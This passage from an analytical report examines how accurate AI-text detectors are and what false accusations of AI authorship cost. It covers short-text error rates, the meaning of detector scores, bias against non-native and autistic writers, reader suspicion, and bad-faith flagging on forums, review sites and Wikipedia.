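The documents in the December study averaged 751 words, about twenty times the length of a 40-word comment. Near-zero error rates on such documents are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on typical forum replies.

Classifiers have trouble with short texts too. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, found that a classifier wrongly flagged 26.9% of human passages cut to 50 words. Training on shorter texts reduced this to 13.2%. Adding a flagging threshold set for 50-word passages reduced it to 1.3%, but the classifier then caught only 67.3% of AI passages. In another classifier test, *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), wrongly flagged human texts averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those correctly passed. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

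The best evidence that detectors work on short text comes from Jabarian and Imas, who found that Pangram's error rates stayed close to zero even on passages of 50 words or fewer. Their material included blogs and reviews, which are closer to forum writing than academic abstracts are, but not discussion replies, which often make little sense alone. Pangram (2026) set a 75-word minimum for version 3.1 of its detector and intended it for long-form writing in complete sentences.

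For many comments, a detector's best output is no verdict. Under a rule proposed by Janga and Zhan, the detector estimates what share of AI text it can catch at a given length and withholds judgement on all texts of that length if the share is too low. When they required it to catch at least half, only Binoculars at 200 tokens met the threshold. Telling a reader that there is not enough text is more useful than giving a confident label on 15 words, which may be little more than noise.

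### A check on essays from before ChatGPT

Admissions essays can be used to test detectors on writing that nobody collected for a benchmark. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of around 250 to 500 words. The applications from 2020 to 2022 were due no later than one day after ChatGPT's release, so almost any that a detector labels as AI-written are false positives.

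GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and reports its confidence as low, medium or high. Pangram 3.1 also had a "mixed" label. The table gives the lowest and highest false-positive rates over the three years, depending on which results count as an accusation.

| What counts as AI | Per essay | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
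| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" and low-confidence labels as AI raises GPTZero's error rate per essay roughly tenfold, and counting "mixed" labels as AI raises Pangram's by roughly as much or more. The rates per applicant are higher because applicants submit several essays and a single wrong label is enough to flag them. In 2022, Pangram gave 11.9% of applicants at least one "AI" or "mixed" label, although hardly any of them could have used a chatbot. The risk of being wrongly flagged also accumulates for people who post frequently.

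Extra text can also change a detector's result. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting left over from converting the files. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A flagger who copies a whole web page into a detector, with its menus and quoted passages, may be scoring words that the author did not write.

Isley and colleagues also asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 later essays on how likely each was to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. The researchers call this far below the accuracy of commercial detectors, but they had no independent record of who wrote the essays and used GPTZero's labels as the correct answers. The comparison therefore measures how often the officers agree with GPTZero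 and can't show which is right when they disagree.

### Human writing that a model has edited

AI-assisted text is hard for detectors partly because people disagree about how to label it. Desai and colleagues counted any human text edited by a model as AI prose, however light the edit. One of their datasets includes edits that changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on AI-edited human texts. The best general models labelled 81–83% of these texts as AI prose, compared with 97–99% of fully AI texts.

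*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, August 2026) tested detectors on 642 academic abstracts. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract and also wrote a new one from the article alone. The table gives the share that each detector scored at 0.5 or above.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
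| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Abstract edited by AI | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

The original abstracts from 2013–15 show that both detectors can avoid flagging human academic prose. Some of the 2023–25 originals probably contain AI text, so flags on those are not necessarily errors. After a model edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged most of them and GPTZero flagged between a third and a half, although researchers had done the science and written the first version.

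Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but the prompt was to make the prose better and more human-sounding, with at least some changes. That allows much more than fixing grammar. The figures probably overstate the risk for someone who only asks a chatbot to correct typos, but are a fair guide for someone who asks it to "make this read better".

Pangram still flags most edited abstracts at a stricter threshold. Raising its cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 on the recent abstracts reduced the share of edited ones it flagged only from 85% to 80%. Most edited abstracts score well above any reasonable cut-off because the detector responds to wording, and much of their wording came from the model.

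Whether these flags should count against the author depends on the site, since an AI-edited comment breaks the rules of Hacker News but not those of LinkedIn. If readers flag a comment because they think a chatbot did the thinking, a prose detector can't provide evidence for or against that. Karr and colleagues likewise note that the scores can't show what was edited or how much of the analysis belongs to the author. People writing in a second language may be especially likely to seek AI editing help, which is one of several reasons detector errors can affect some groups more than others.

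### What a percentage score means

"87% AI" looks like an 87% chance that AI wrote the text. It may be several other things, depending on the tool.

A detector's percentage score is often the share of passages it labelled as AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) computes a book's score as the number of passages that Pangram did not label human, divided by the total. A score of 20% means that Pangram gave one passage in five some kind of AI label, including "assisted". This works reasonably well for a book, but a comment of three or four sentences contains only one or two passages. Its score will usually be 0% or 100%, and a score of "100% AI" can come from a single label.

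Sometimes the number describes one passage. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, which quotes the company's technical documentation, gives the formula:

assistance score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

A score of 0.5 can mean either that the detector is certain a person wrote the passage and a model polished it, or that it is evenly split between "entirely human" and "entirely AI". According to the documentation, the score is not the probability of the label shown with it, and the "high", "medium" and "low" confidence ratings are not calibrated probabilities. "High confidence" therefore does not correspond to a fixed accuracy rate such as 95%.

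None of these numbers is the chance that a particular author used AI, because that chance also depends on the base rate of AI use, which is not available to the detector. They also don't measure how much of the work AI did, since a person may spend a week on an argument and then have a model rewrite it in a minute. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) adds that Pangram 4.1 is not designed to assess some material, including AI translations and lists of references.

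Janga and Zhan turn a detector's score into a less misleading number. They compare it with the scores of known human texts of about the same length and calculate the share that score at least as high. If 4 of 999 human texts do so, the result is (1 + 4) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.5%, so about one human text in 200 would score this high. This is a false-positive rate, which a moderator can combine with a base rate, and not the probability that AI wrote the text. It is valid only if the comparison texts resemble the one in question. News articles, for example, would be a poor match for teenagers' forum posts.

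### When flaggers share a detector

People now use detector scores to accuse authors in public. Danco (2026), in *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, calls the claim that a text is 100% AI "the new Scarlet Letter" for mocking people's posts. A pasted score looks like independent confirmation of a reader's suspicion, but only the first run of a reliable detector adds much evidence, because the same tool will usually give the same answer for the same text.

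If three readers judge a human post for themselves, each wrongly flags 5% of human posts, and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly flag the same post about once in 8,000 human posts. If they instead paste the post into the same detector, which wrongly flags 1% of human posts, each reader is five times less likely to be wrong, but all three will be wrong together once in 100 human posts. A site that acts on three flags would then penalise 80 times as many honest authors as it would if the readers judged for themselves.

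This need not involve any coordination. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about 10,000 people use Pangram's browser extension. They may see a verdict on a post before reading it. Others may flag a post because someone has pasted a score beneath it, without running a detector themselves. Substack also uses Pangram, so readers who complain there and the company that receives their complaints may be relying on the same software.

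Running a second detector is a better check than running the first one again. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero disagreed on 118, labelling 108 of those human when Pangram had labelled them AI. Nobody knows which detector was right in each case, but the disagreement shows that someone who wants a particular verdict can try several tools and post the result that suits them. eesel AI's *Pangram 4* notes that even one tool can give contradictory results when a user scans excerpts separately instead of the whole document.

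A site can reduce the double counting by asking flaggers which detector they used, if any, and counting all flags based on the same tool as one piece of evidence. Moderators need this information too, because if ten readers flagged a post for its Pangram score, a moderator who checks it with Pangram will see the same score and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

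## Which human authors are wrongly accused

A detector's overall false-positive rate is an average, so the detector can wrongly flag one group of people far more often than that rate suggests. The overall rate does limit how high a group's rate can be. If non-native speakers write 5% of human posts and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of all human posts, it can wrongly flag at most 2% of theirs, which would happen if all its errors were on their posts. If the overall rate is 5%, the detector could be flagging every post by a non-native speaker and no other human posts.

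### Essays by non-native English writers

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

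New papers still cite the 61.3% figure. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) uses it to argue that detection tools are discriminatory as well as unreliable. A systematic review of medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports similar median false-positive rates from six experiments, 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers. It concludes that a non-native speaker is about 17 times as likely as a native speaker to be falsely accused on a single submission. These figures describe the detectors tested, and detectors have changed a great deal since 2023.

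*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same 179 essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is less than half the rate of the best detector in 2023 (48%), but it would still mean falsely flagging more than one in five honest test-takers. With only 91 TOEFL essays in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, and other products may do better or worse.

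The two sets of essays also differ in more than the writers' first language, since one comes from a language exam and the other from American schoolchildren. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, criticises fairness research for looking for inequality only in attributes of the writer, such as language status or dialect, when writing conditions also affect the verdict.

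In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, a quarter of whom were still learning English. They tested whether gender, race, English-learner status or economic disadvantage affected a detector's errors after allowing for the length and predictability of the text. The effect was both statistically significant and more than minor in only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute.

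English-learner status had the most consistent effect. Most detectors scored learners' essays as more machine-like, and the effect passed both tests for four of the 16 detectors. Non-White learners fared worse than White learners. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by better-off pupils than by economically disadvantaged ones.

The three detectors with the widest gaps between learners and other pupils barely work. Stowe and colleagues also measured how often each detector scored an AI essay above a human one, which would happen half the time by chance. These three did so 26%, 48% and 67% of the time. Desklib, the most accurate at 99%, had a gap of only 0.001 in its average scores, compared with 0.180 for the worst. A detector that rarely gives human essays high scores makes few errors that could fall more heavily on one group. But accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness, because Glimpse,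 which came second at 95%, still had a gap of 0.047.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, reports no statistically significant bias against English learners in its own tests. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported that over 16,000 institutions used its software. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin did find a significant difference on texts below its 300-word minimum. Most forum comments are shorter than that, so the finding of no significant bias does not apply to them.

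### Why some human prose looks machine-made

Liang and colleagues explained their result in terms of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, which the researchers attributed to the writers' limited range of expression. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

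Limited vocabulary is only part of the explanation. Al Ali and colleagues scored essays for predictability, with higher scores meaning less predictable text. English learners' essays averaged 2.5 and American pupils' 2.99, in line with Liang and colleagues' finding. In Czech, however, learners scored higher than native schoolchildren, 3.48 to 3.19. According to the researchers, learners use fewer words, which makes their text more predictable, but they also make mistakes, which makes it less predictable. Mistakes matter more in Czech because its word endings are complicated. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of the learners' Czech essays and 1% of the native children's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

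A difference between groups can also have nothing to do with their writing. One detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained seemed to wrongly flag native children's essays much less often than learners' essays, but it was responding to a special space character in the native children's files. When the researchers replaced that character with an ordinary space, the share of native children's essays that the detector classified correctly fell from 71.6% to 42.4%, below the share for learners.

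If mistakes make a text look human, correcting them should make it look more like AI. Smirnov (2026) found this effect in *Amplifying, Not Learning*. Minimal grammar corrections raised a detector's estimate that AI had written a non-native writer's essay by 0.15 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise was about three times as large as for fluent native writing, and similar edits to clean newspaper prose barely changed the estimate.

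Having a chatbot make the corrections is riskier still. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss an experiment in which ChatGPT polished human-written letters to journals. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the letters as human before polishing and flagged 75% to 85% of them afterwards. Du and Koga object that, when comparing language groups, the experimenters counted authors at American institutions as native speakers, though many grew up elsewhere.

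Human editors can also change a detector's verdict. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers with the versions native-speaking editors returned between 2018 and 2025. Both versions have the same author and content, so any change in score comes from the wording. The editing firm, Wordvice, prohibits AI rewriting but lets its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors. The table shows how often seven of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged documents from before ChatGPT.

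| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The detector matters far more than the editing. Log-rank flags the same author's writing as AI-generated every time, while Binoculars almost never does. Editing made documents score as more machine-like with Fast-DetectGPT and less so with MAGE, and more editing tended to produce larger shifts. An author who hires an editor therefore cannot know whether the edited text will look more or less suspicious.

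The comparison has no documents by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native academics fare worse than native speakers. It also covers only publicly available detectors, not commercial ones such as Pangram or GPTZero. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which sells editing, though the finding that editing sometimes raises AI scores is unlikely to help its sales.

Formal writers are also wrongly flagged, whatever their language background. At its default threshold, one detector that Smirnov tested flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* articles and 70% of formal student essays. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study that found literature reviews especially prone to false positives, presumably because their style is formulaic. Writers who closely follow a genre's conventions produce predictable text, as language models do.

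Smirnov argues that further training can't remove the bias without also weakening the detector. Developers often build a detector by taking a model that has already learned from a lot of ordinary text and training it on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Smirnov found that the original model already ordered texts by how typical they were, and that the extra training mostly exaggerated this ordering. A simple classifier built on the original model, with only about 25 labelled examples of each kind, scored text from unfamiliar AI models above human text 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the fully trained detector. When Smirnov compared only human and AI texts that were equally typical, the trained detector's success rate fell from 85% to 58%, close to chance.

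On this account, typicality is the main clue that still works on AI models the detector has never seen, but it is also why detectors flag careful human writers. Smirnov tried six kinds of remedy, but some left the false flags in place and others ruined detection. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar models, a detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar collections, compared with only 13% when the human writing came from a familiar kind of source. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes the related argument that any detector that sees only a single text, however good, must trade detection power against false accusations.

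This seems to conflict with Al Ali and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between the predictability of the English essays and Plagramme's scores. But they measured predictability with a separate language model. Smirnov also found that such an outside measure no longer correlated with the detector's scores once texts were the same length, while the detector's own representation of typicality tracked the scores almost exactly. Plagramme is a closed product, so it is unknown whether it works this way.

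The argument is also compatible with the near-zero error rates of Pangram and GPTZero on ordinary English prose, because it applies to detectors that encounter new AI models and unfamiliar human writing. A company can keep retraining its detector on the output of each new model and on human texts that the detector wrongly flagged. The people most at risk are therefore those whose kind of writing the company has not collected.

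### Autistic writers, minority speech and other languages

The evidence on other groups is thinner. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley ran the old OpenAI detector on posts from 13 Reddit communities for autistic people and 12 general ones. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others. The posts from the autism communities were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After the researchers allowed for other features of the text, posts from the autism communities had 50% higher odds of being flagged.

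The difference is consistent but small, about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Its cause is unclear, since the posts from the autism communities were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others. The researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted, and OpenAI designed the detector to recognise GPT-2, a much weaker model than those in use now. The result is a good reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it is weak evidence of how those detectors treat them.

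Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, tested detectors on comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have posted AI text. The table shows what share of comments from three Reddit communities each detector flagged.

| Detector | Democrats | Republicans | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |
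| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal discussion and may marginalise Black and LGBTQ+ users. The table supports only a weaker claim, that the community flagged most depends on the detector. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter most often, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it least often. Ghostbuster also flagged Republicans more than Democrats, and Binoculars flagged the two almost equally. No community did well, since the lowest rate in the table is 8.7%.

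The researchers also collected YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ topics. Ghostbuster flagged 28.2% of those under CNN videos, compared with 17.3% of CNN comments in general. But anyone can comment on these topics, including people hostile to the group, so these figures don't show how often detectors flag LGBTQ+ authors.

Results on dialect are similarly hard to interpret. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a study by employees of Grammarly's parent company, tested four detectors on human writing from many groups. Its recall score appears to be the share of human texts that a detector recognises as human. Desklib scored 0.20 on short messages in African American English, 0.26 on Singaporean English and 0.35 on standard American English, compared with around 0.85 on student essays. Most of the drop from essays also occurs in standard English, so the most likely cause is the messages' short length.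 Dialect may still explain some of the gap between the three groups, because two other detectors also did best on standard English. But the messages came from different collections, so differences in length or subject might explain that too.

AI detectors can wrongly flag much of the human writing in a language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. They flagged 0%, 11.8%, 25.5%, 59.3% and 81.4% of the passages. Desklib, the most accurate of the five on American essays, flagged 59.3% overall and 79.6% of student reports and essays. The detector that flagged no human passages also caught no AI passages. If AI had written 5% of submissions, 97% of the worst detector's flags would fall on honest writers.

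Some of the supposedly human passages were damaged or read like machine translation, but this does not explain the result. The worst detector also flagged 28 of 33 passages that the study's author, a native speaker, had checked and judged sound. Turnitin does not produce AI reports for Kazakh, and GPTZero and Pangram don't list it as a supported language. But a suspicious reader can still paste Kazakh text into a free detector and get a verdict in the usual format.

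### Whom readers suspect

Detectors analyze only the text, but readers often also see the author's name, photograph and profile. Stowe and colleagues asked human annotators to classify student essays. The annotators were 45% to 53% accurate, about the same as guessing, but showed no significant bias by gender, race, English-learner status or economic status.

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman tested whether an author's apparent identity affects suspicion of AI use. In three preregistered experiments, American adults reviewed fictional freelance marketing writers. Each participant saw four profiles, each with a name, a photograph and a press release of 300 to 400 words, and read that the freelancers might have used AI. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers had altered half of them to sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences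 and replacing common words with rarer ones. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". The table shows how often participants thought that AI had written the text.

| Experiment | Participants | Suspected of using AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% | Significant |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% | Not significant |
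| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, White American 35.1% | Significant only before allowing for writing style |

Kadoma and colleagues predicted that readers would suspect men and White freelancers more, because people associate them with technology, and East Asian freelancers more, because people assume they need help with English. Only the prediction about gender clearly held, and only for the altered press releases. Participants suspected men and women about equally when the writing was plain. In the race and nationality experiments, the altered wording had a much clearer effect on suspicion than the author's identity.

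These results come from two names per group, one kind of text and participants whom the researchers had told to consider AI use. Real readers may rely more on stereotypes when they know less about what to look for, or less when nobody has raised the question of AI. The experiments also measure suspicion, and only some suspicious readers flag a text. Perhaps the most striking result is that participants suspected AI in more than a third of their judgements, although people had written every press release.

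### What an accusation costs

The same experiments provide the best measurement of the harm to the accused. Participants rated how likely they would be to hire each freelancer on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who were sure that a person had written the text gave around 75, and those who were sure that AI had written it gave around 40. The drop was similar for men and women, Black and White freelancers, and East Asian and White American freelancers, so any inequality comes from who is suspected more often. If one group is suspected seven percentage points more often and each suspicion lowers the rating by 35 points, its members lose an extra two or three points on average.

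The 35-point drop may overstate the effect of suspicion. The researchers chose which names and style each participant saw, but they did not control who became suspicious. Some participants may have disliked a press release first and then blamed AI, as book reviewers do when they call formulaic writing "AI-generated". Quality ratings also fell as suspicion rose, but this could mean either that suspicion lowered the ratings or that dislike of the writing raised suspicion.

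Reports from accused people are a different kind of evidence, because usually nobody has checked whether they wrote the work themselves. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as White or Latino teenagers said so. Some of the accused teenagers may have used AI, and the survey can't identify which ones.

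The cause of the racial gap is also unclear. Stowe and colleagues found that a writer's race had only small and inconsistent effects on detectors' results, and Kadoma and colleagues found no significant effect on readers' judgments. Neither study tested teachers judging pupils they know, and teachers may use detectors or suspect pupils more readily in some schools than in others. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* cites British surveys in which women worried more than men about false accusations. The surveys measured fear of accusation, which can change how people write even if no one accuses them.

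WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, a deaf woman who relied on writing to communicate as a child. When Campbell answered a question about mental health on Reddit, opening and closing with encouragement, someone replied that AI had written the answer. WHYY's reporter found roughly a dozen exchanges over five months in which Campbell defended herself against such accusations, some of which turned into harassment. The evidence that the accusations were false is Campbell's own account. Campbell thinks people mistake competent writing for AI, but this is a guess, since the accusers seldom gave reasons.

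Chambers and Kelley collect similar reports from autistic people, including a professor accused of using AI to write emails and a student who thought their "formulaic" prose had led to an accusation. Cases in which an outside party ruled on the accusation are rarer. In one, the accusation against the prize-nominated author whose work *Granta* checked with Claude in 2026 led to a decision that there had been no misconduct.

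Some writers respond by changing their style. Campbell gave up em dashes after reading that they were a sign of AI, and began inserting mistakes, which she called "painful". *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, an opinion piece, warns that researchers, especially non-native speakers, may force a "human touch" into their papers to avoid accusation. This response is plausible, but neither source shows how common it is.

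Changing one's writing to avoid accusation may not work. Smirnov's results suggest that small mistakes lower a detector's score, but heavy corruption raises it again. Readers are less predictable, and the Vermont students named both errors and the absence of errors as signs of AI. Kadoma and colleagues' participants became more suspicious when rare words replaced common ones, while the detectors of 2023 flagged more essays when ChatGPT made the words simpler. A non-native writer who chose plain words to avoid readers' suspicion could therefore have made a detector more likely to flag the essay.

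## Why people flag, and how flagging is abused

Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. The features that separate AI prose from human prose did not predict which human comments drew an accusation. Some writers change their style to avoid accusation, but this finding gives reason to doubt that their style provoked it.

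People may flag a post as "AI" to complain about its origin or quality, but some make the accusation to silence the author or get the post taken down.

### Accusations that do not follow the prose

Miklian and Katsos had a language model judge 7,500 sampled accusations of AI use, and they coded 300 confirmed accusations by the accuser's purpose. Over the period, the share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites. Older insults for fake posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf", did not rise in the same way, so the growth was not just a general increase in rudeness or suspicion. "Slop" now makes up 94% of the insulting labels. The dominant tone moved from mockery towards protest and gatekeeping (policing what belongs in a discussion).

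Miklian and Katsos matched comments that someone had accused of being AI-generated with similar comments that nobody had accused. If accusers were responding to machine-like prose, people who happen to write like a chatbot should have drawn more accusations, but they did not. Miklian and Katsos conclude that people use these accusations to police authenticity, not to screen for AI.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only human text and so only the accusers' mistakes. Readers who caught nearly every AI comment and made their few errors at random would produce the same result. So would sincere readers who relied on false rules, like the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' experiment who treated any uncommon word as a sign of AI. The rise of "slop" is better evidence about motive, because calling something slop is a judgement of its worth.

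Miklian and Katsos also argue that better detectors can't end these accusations, because accusers increasingly aren't trying to identify AI. They are probably right about the accusers, since someone who thinks a comment is worthless will not change their mind because a detector labels it human. But a good detector could still help the accused author respond and give a site grounds to disregard the flag.

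### Blaming AI for a disappointing book

In book reviews, complaints about quality can turn into claims that AI wrote the book. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in February and March 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review asserted that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews passed the threshold.

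| Category | Low-star reviews | Suspecting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

The 35.1% figure is fragile because it rests on 37 reviews, and the 13 accusations among them concern only three books. Nine are about one self-published title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*. Books about making money with ChatGPT may well contain its output, so some of these reviewers could be right.

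A book's subject may also affect how readers explain their disappointment. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, Dibia found that 13.0% of those for books in the three AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. Someone reading a book about chatbots already has AI in mind as an explanation for thin writing. But AI books may also contain more AI text, and Dibia's data can't separate the two causes.

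Reviewers who suspected AI also showed other signs of annoyance. Of the reviews that mentioned suspected AI use, 68.4% gave one star, compared with 50.1% of the other low-star reviews. One reviewer of a security certification guide thought the same flaws in its prose could come from AI slop, poor editing, or an author whose first language was not English.

Dibia's figures imply that the two accusations against books older than ChatGPT were among roughly 220 low-star reviews of books published before 2023, a rate of about 1%. The rate for newer books was about 5%. This difference is some evidence that reviewers were responding to something real, since only the newer books could contain AI text. But the comparison makes reviewers look more discerning than they were, because many reviews of the older books were probably written before ChatGPT existed, when nobody would have blamed it.

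Dibia calls suspicion "ambient" when a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" to criticise writing that seems generic, and "corroborated" when several reviewers of the same book make the accusation independently and cite concrete evidence. Concrete evidence was rare in the 38 reviews. Two turned out not to mention AI authorship. Of the other 36, seven gave no reason, and 19 relied mainly on prose style, shallow content or poor writing. Only four pointed to visible AI output, such as a strange illustration, and three to an author who did not seem to exist.

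Agreement between reviewers was not enough to make an accusation convincing. Eight books drew at least two accusations, but reviewers cited concrete evidence for only four of them. Four reviewers accused the same guide to a computing certificate, but they either complained about style and bad writing or gave no reason. Such guides follow a published list of exam topics and are formulaic whoever writes them. Dibia suggests that a site should warn readers about a book only when reviewers agree and cite concrete evidence. That rule would have picked out two gardening books and the two most-accused books on generative AI.

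The rule would not guarantee independence, because reviewers can read earlier reviews before writing their own. Amazon lists the most helpful reviews first, so later reviewers see an accusation that other customers liked early on. Other people can check concrete evidence, but it can also mislead. An author with no trace online may be using a pen name, and an AI-generated picture doesn't show that AI wrote the text.

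### Flags that enforce a norm

On Wikipedia, editors tag pages as part of a shared clean-up project, and many of their tags are no doubt careful. But Morgenstern and colleagues found that three of the 797 editors who used the tag had placed 70% of the tags, so the total is far from 11,882 independent judgements.

The reasons editors give have also become less specific. About half the tags came with a written reason. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while the share that cited an outside authority rose above 80%. At first that authority was usually an essay listing the signs of AI writing, but from July it was mostly a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up. Editors cited the noticeboard 1,801 times, and in 1,475 of those cases the link was the entire reason. The three most prolific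 editors adopted these habits first, and the rest followed about two months later.

A link to the noticeboard may be better evidence than a complaint about em dashes if it leads to a thorough discussion of the page. But the link itself shows only that other editors have already noticed the problem. It gives the page's author no specific claim to answer, and a second editor who adds a tag because of the noticeboard may not have judged the page independently.

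Morgenstern and colleagues also asked the Vermont students about an invented conversation on "ghosting", or cutting off contact without explanation. Person A called it never acceptable, Person B replied that some situations were more complicated, and Person A answered "this feels very chatgpt". Asked why Person A wrote that, many students pointed to dashes or to Person B's balanced tone. Others thought Person A just wanted to end the argument. One wrote that the remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up". These answers show that some young people recognise the accusation as a way to silence someone, but they don't show how often people use it that way.

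Interviews with accusers suggest that an artist's conduct matters as well as the evidence. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of Chinese communities where people commission anime-style drawings for *But Can You Draw It Live?* These communities have developed the "AI duidu", a bet in which an accused artist draws live on camera and the audience votes on whether AI made an earlier picture. Most people who doubted an artist kept quiet. Those who went public usually had visual evidence, such as a braided chain that broke off for no reason, but the artist's manner often decided whether the dispute grew. One accuser issued a challenge after receiving a reply in an "unfriendly tone", and another called an artist who denied everything "too brazen".

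Attempts to prove innocence could make matters worse. One artist posted a video of the drawing process, and a sceptic objected that it began with finished line work and no draft. An honest artist who works in an unusual order, or who answers an insult angrily, might look as guilty as one who used AI.

### Direct evidence of bad faith

All these accusers could believe what they write. Bad-faith flagging means flagging an item for some purpose other than reporting its origin, such as punishing an opponent. It becomes brigading when a group coordinates its flags or votes to get a target penalised. One person can imitate such a group by running many accounts that look like independent users, known as Sybil accounts.

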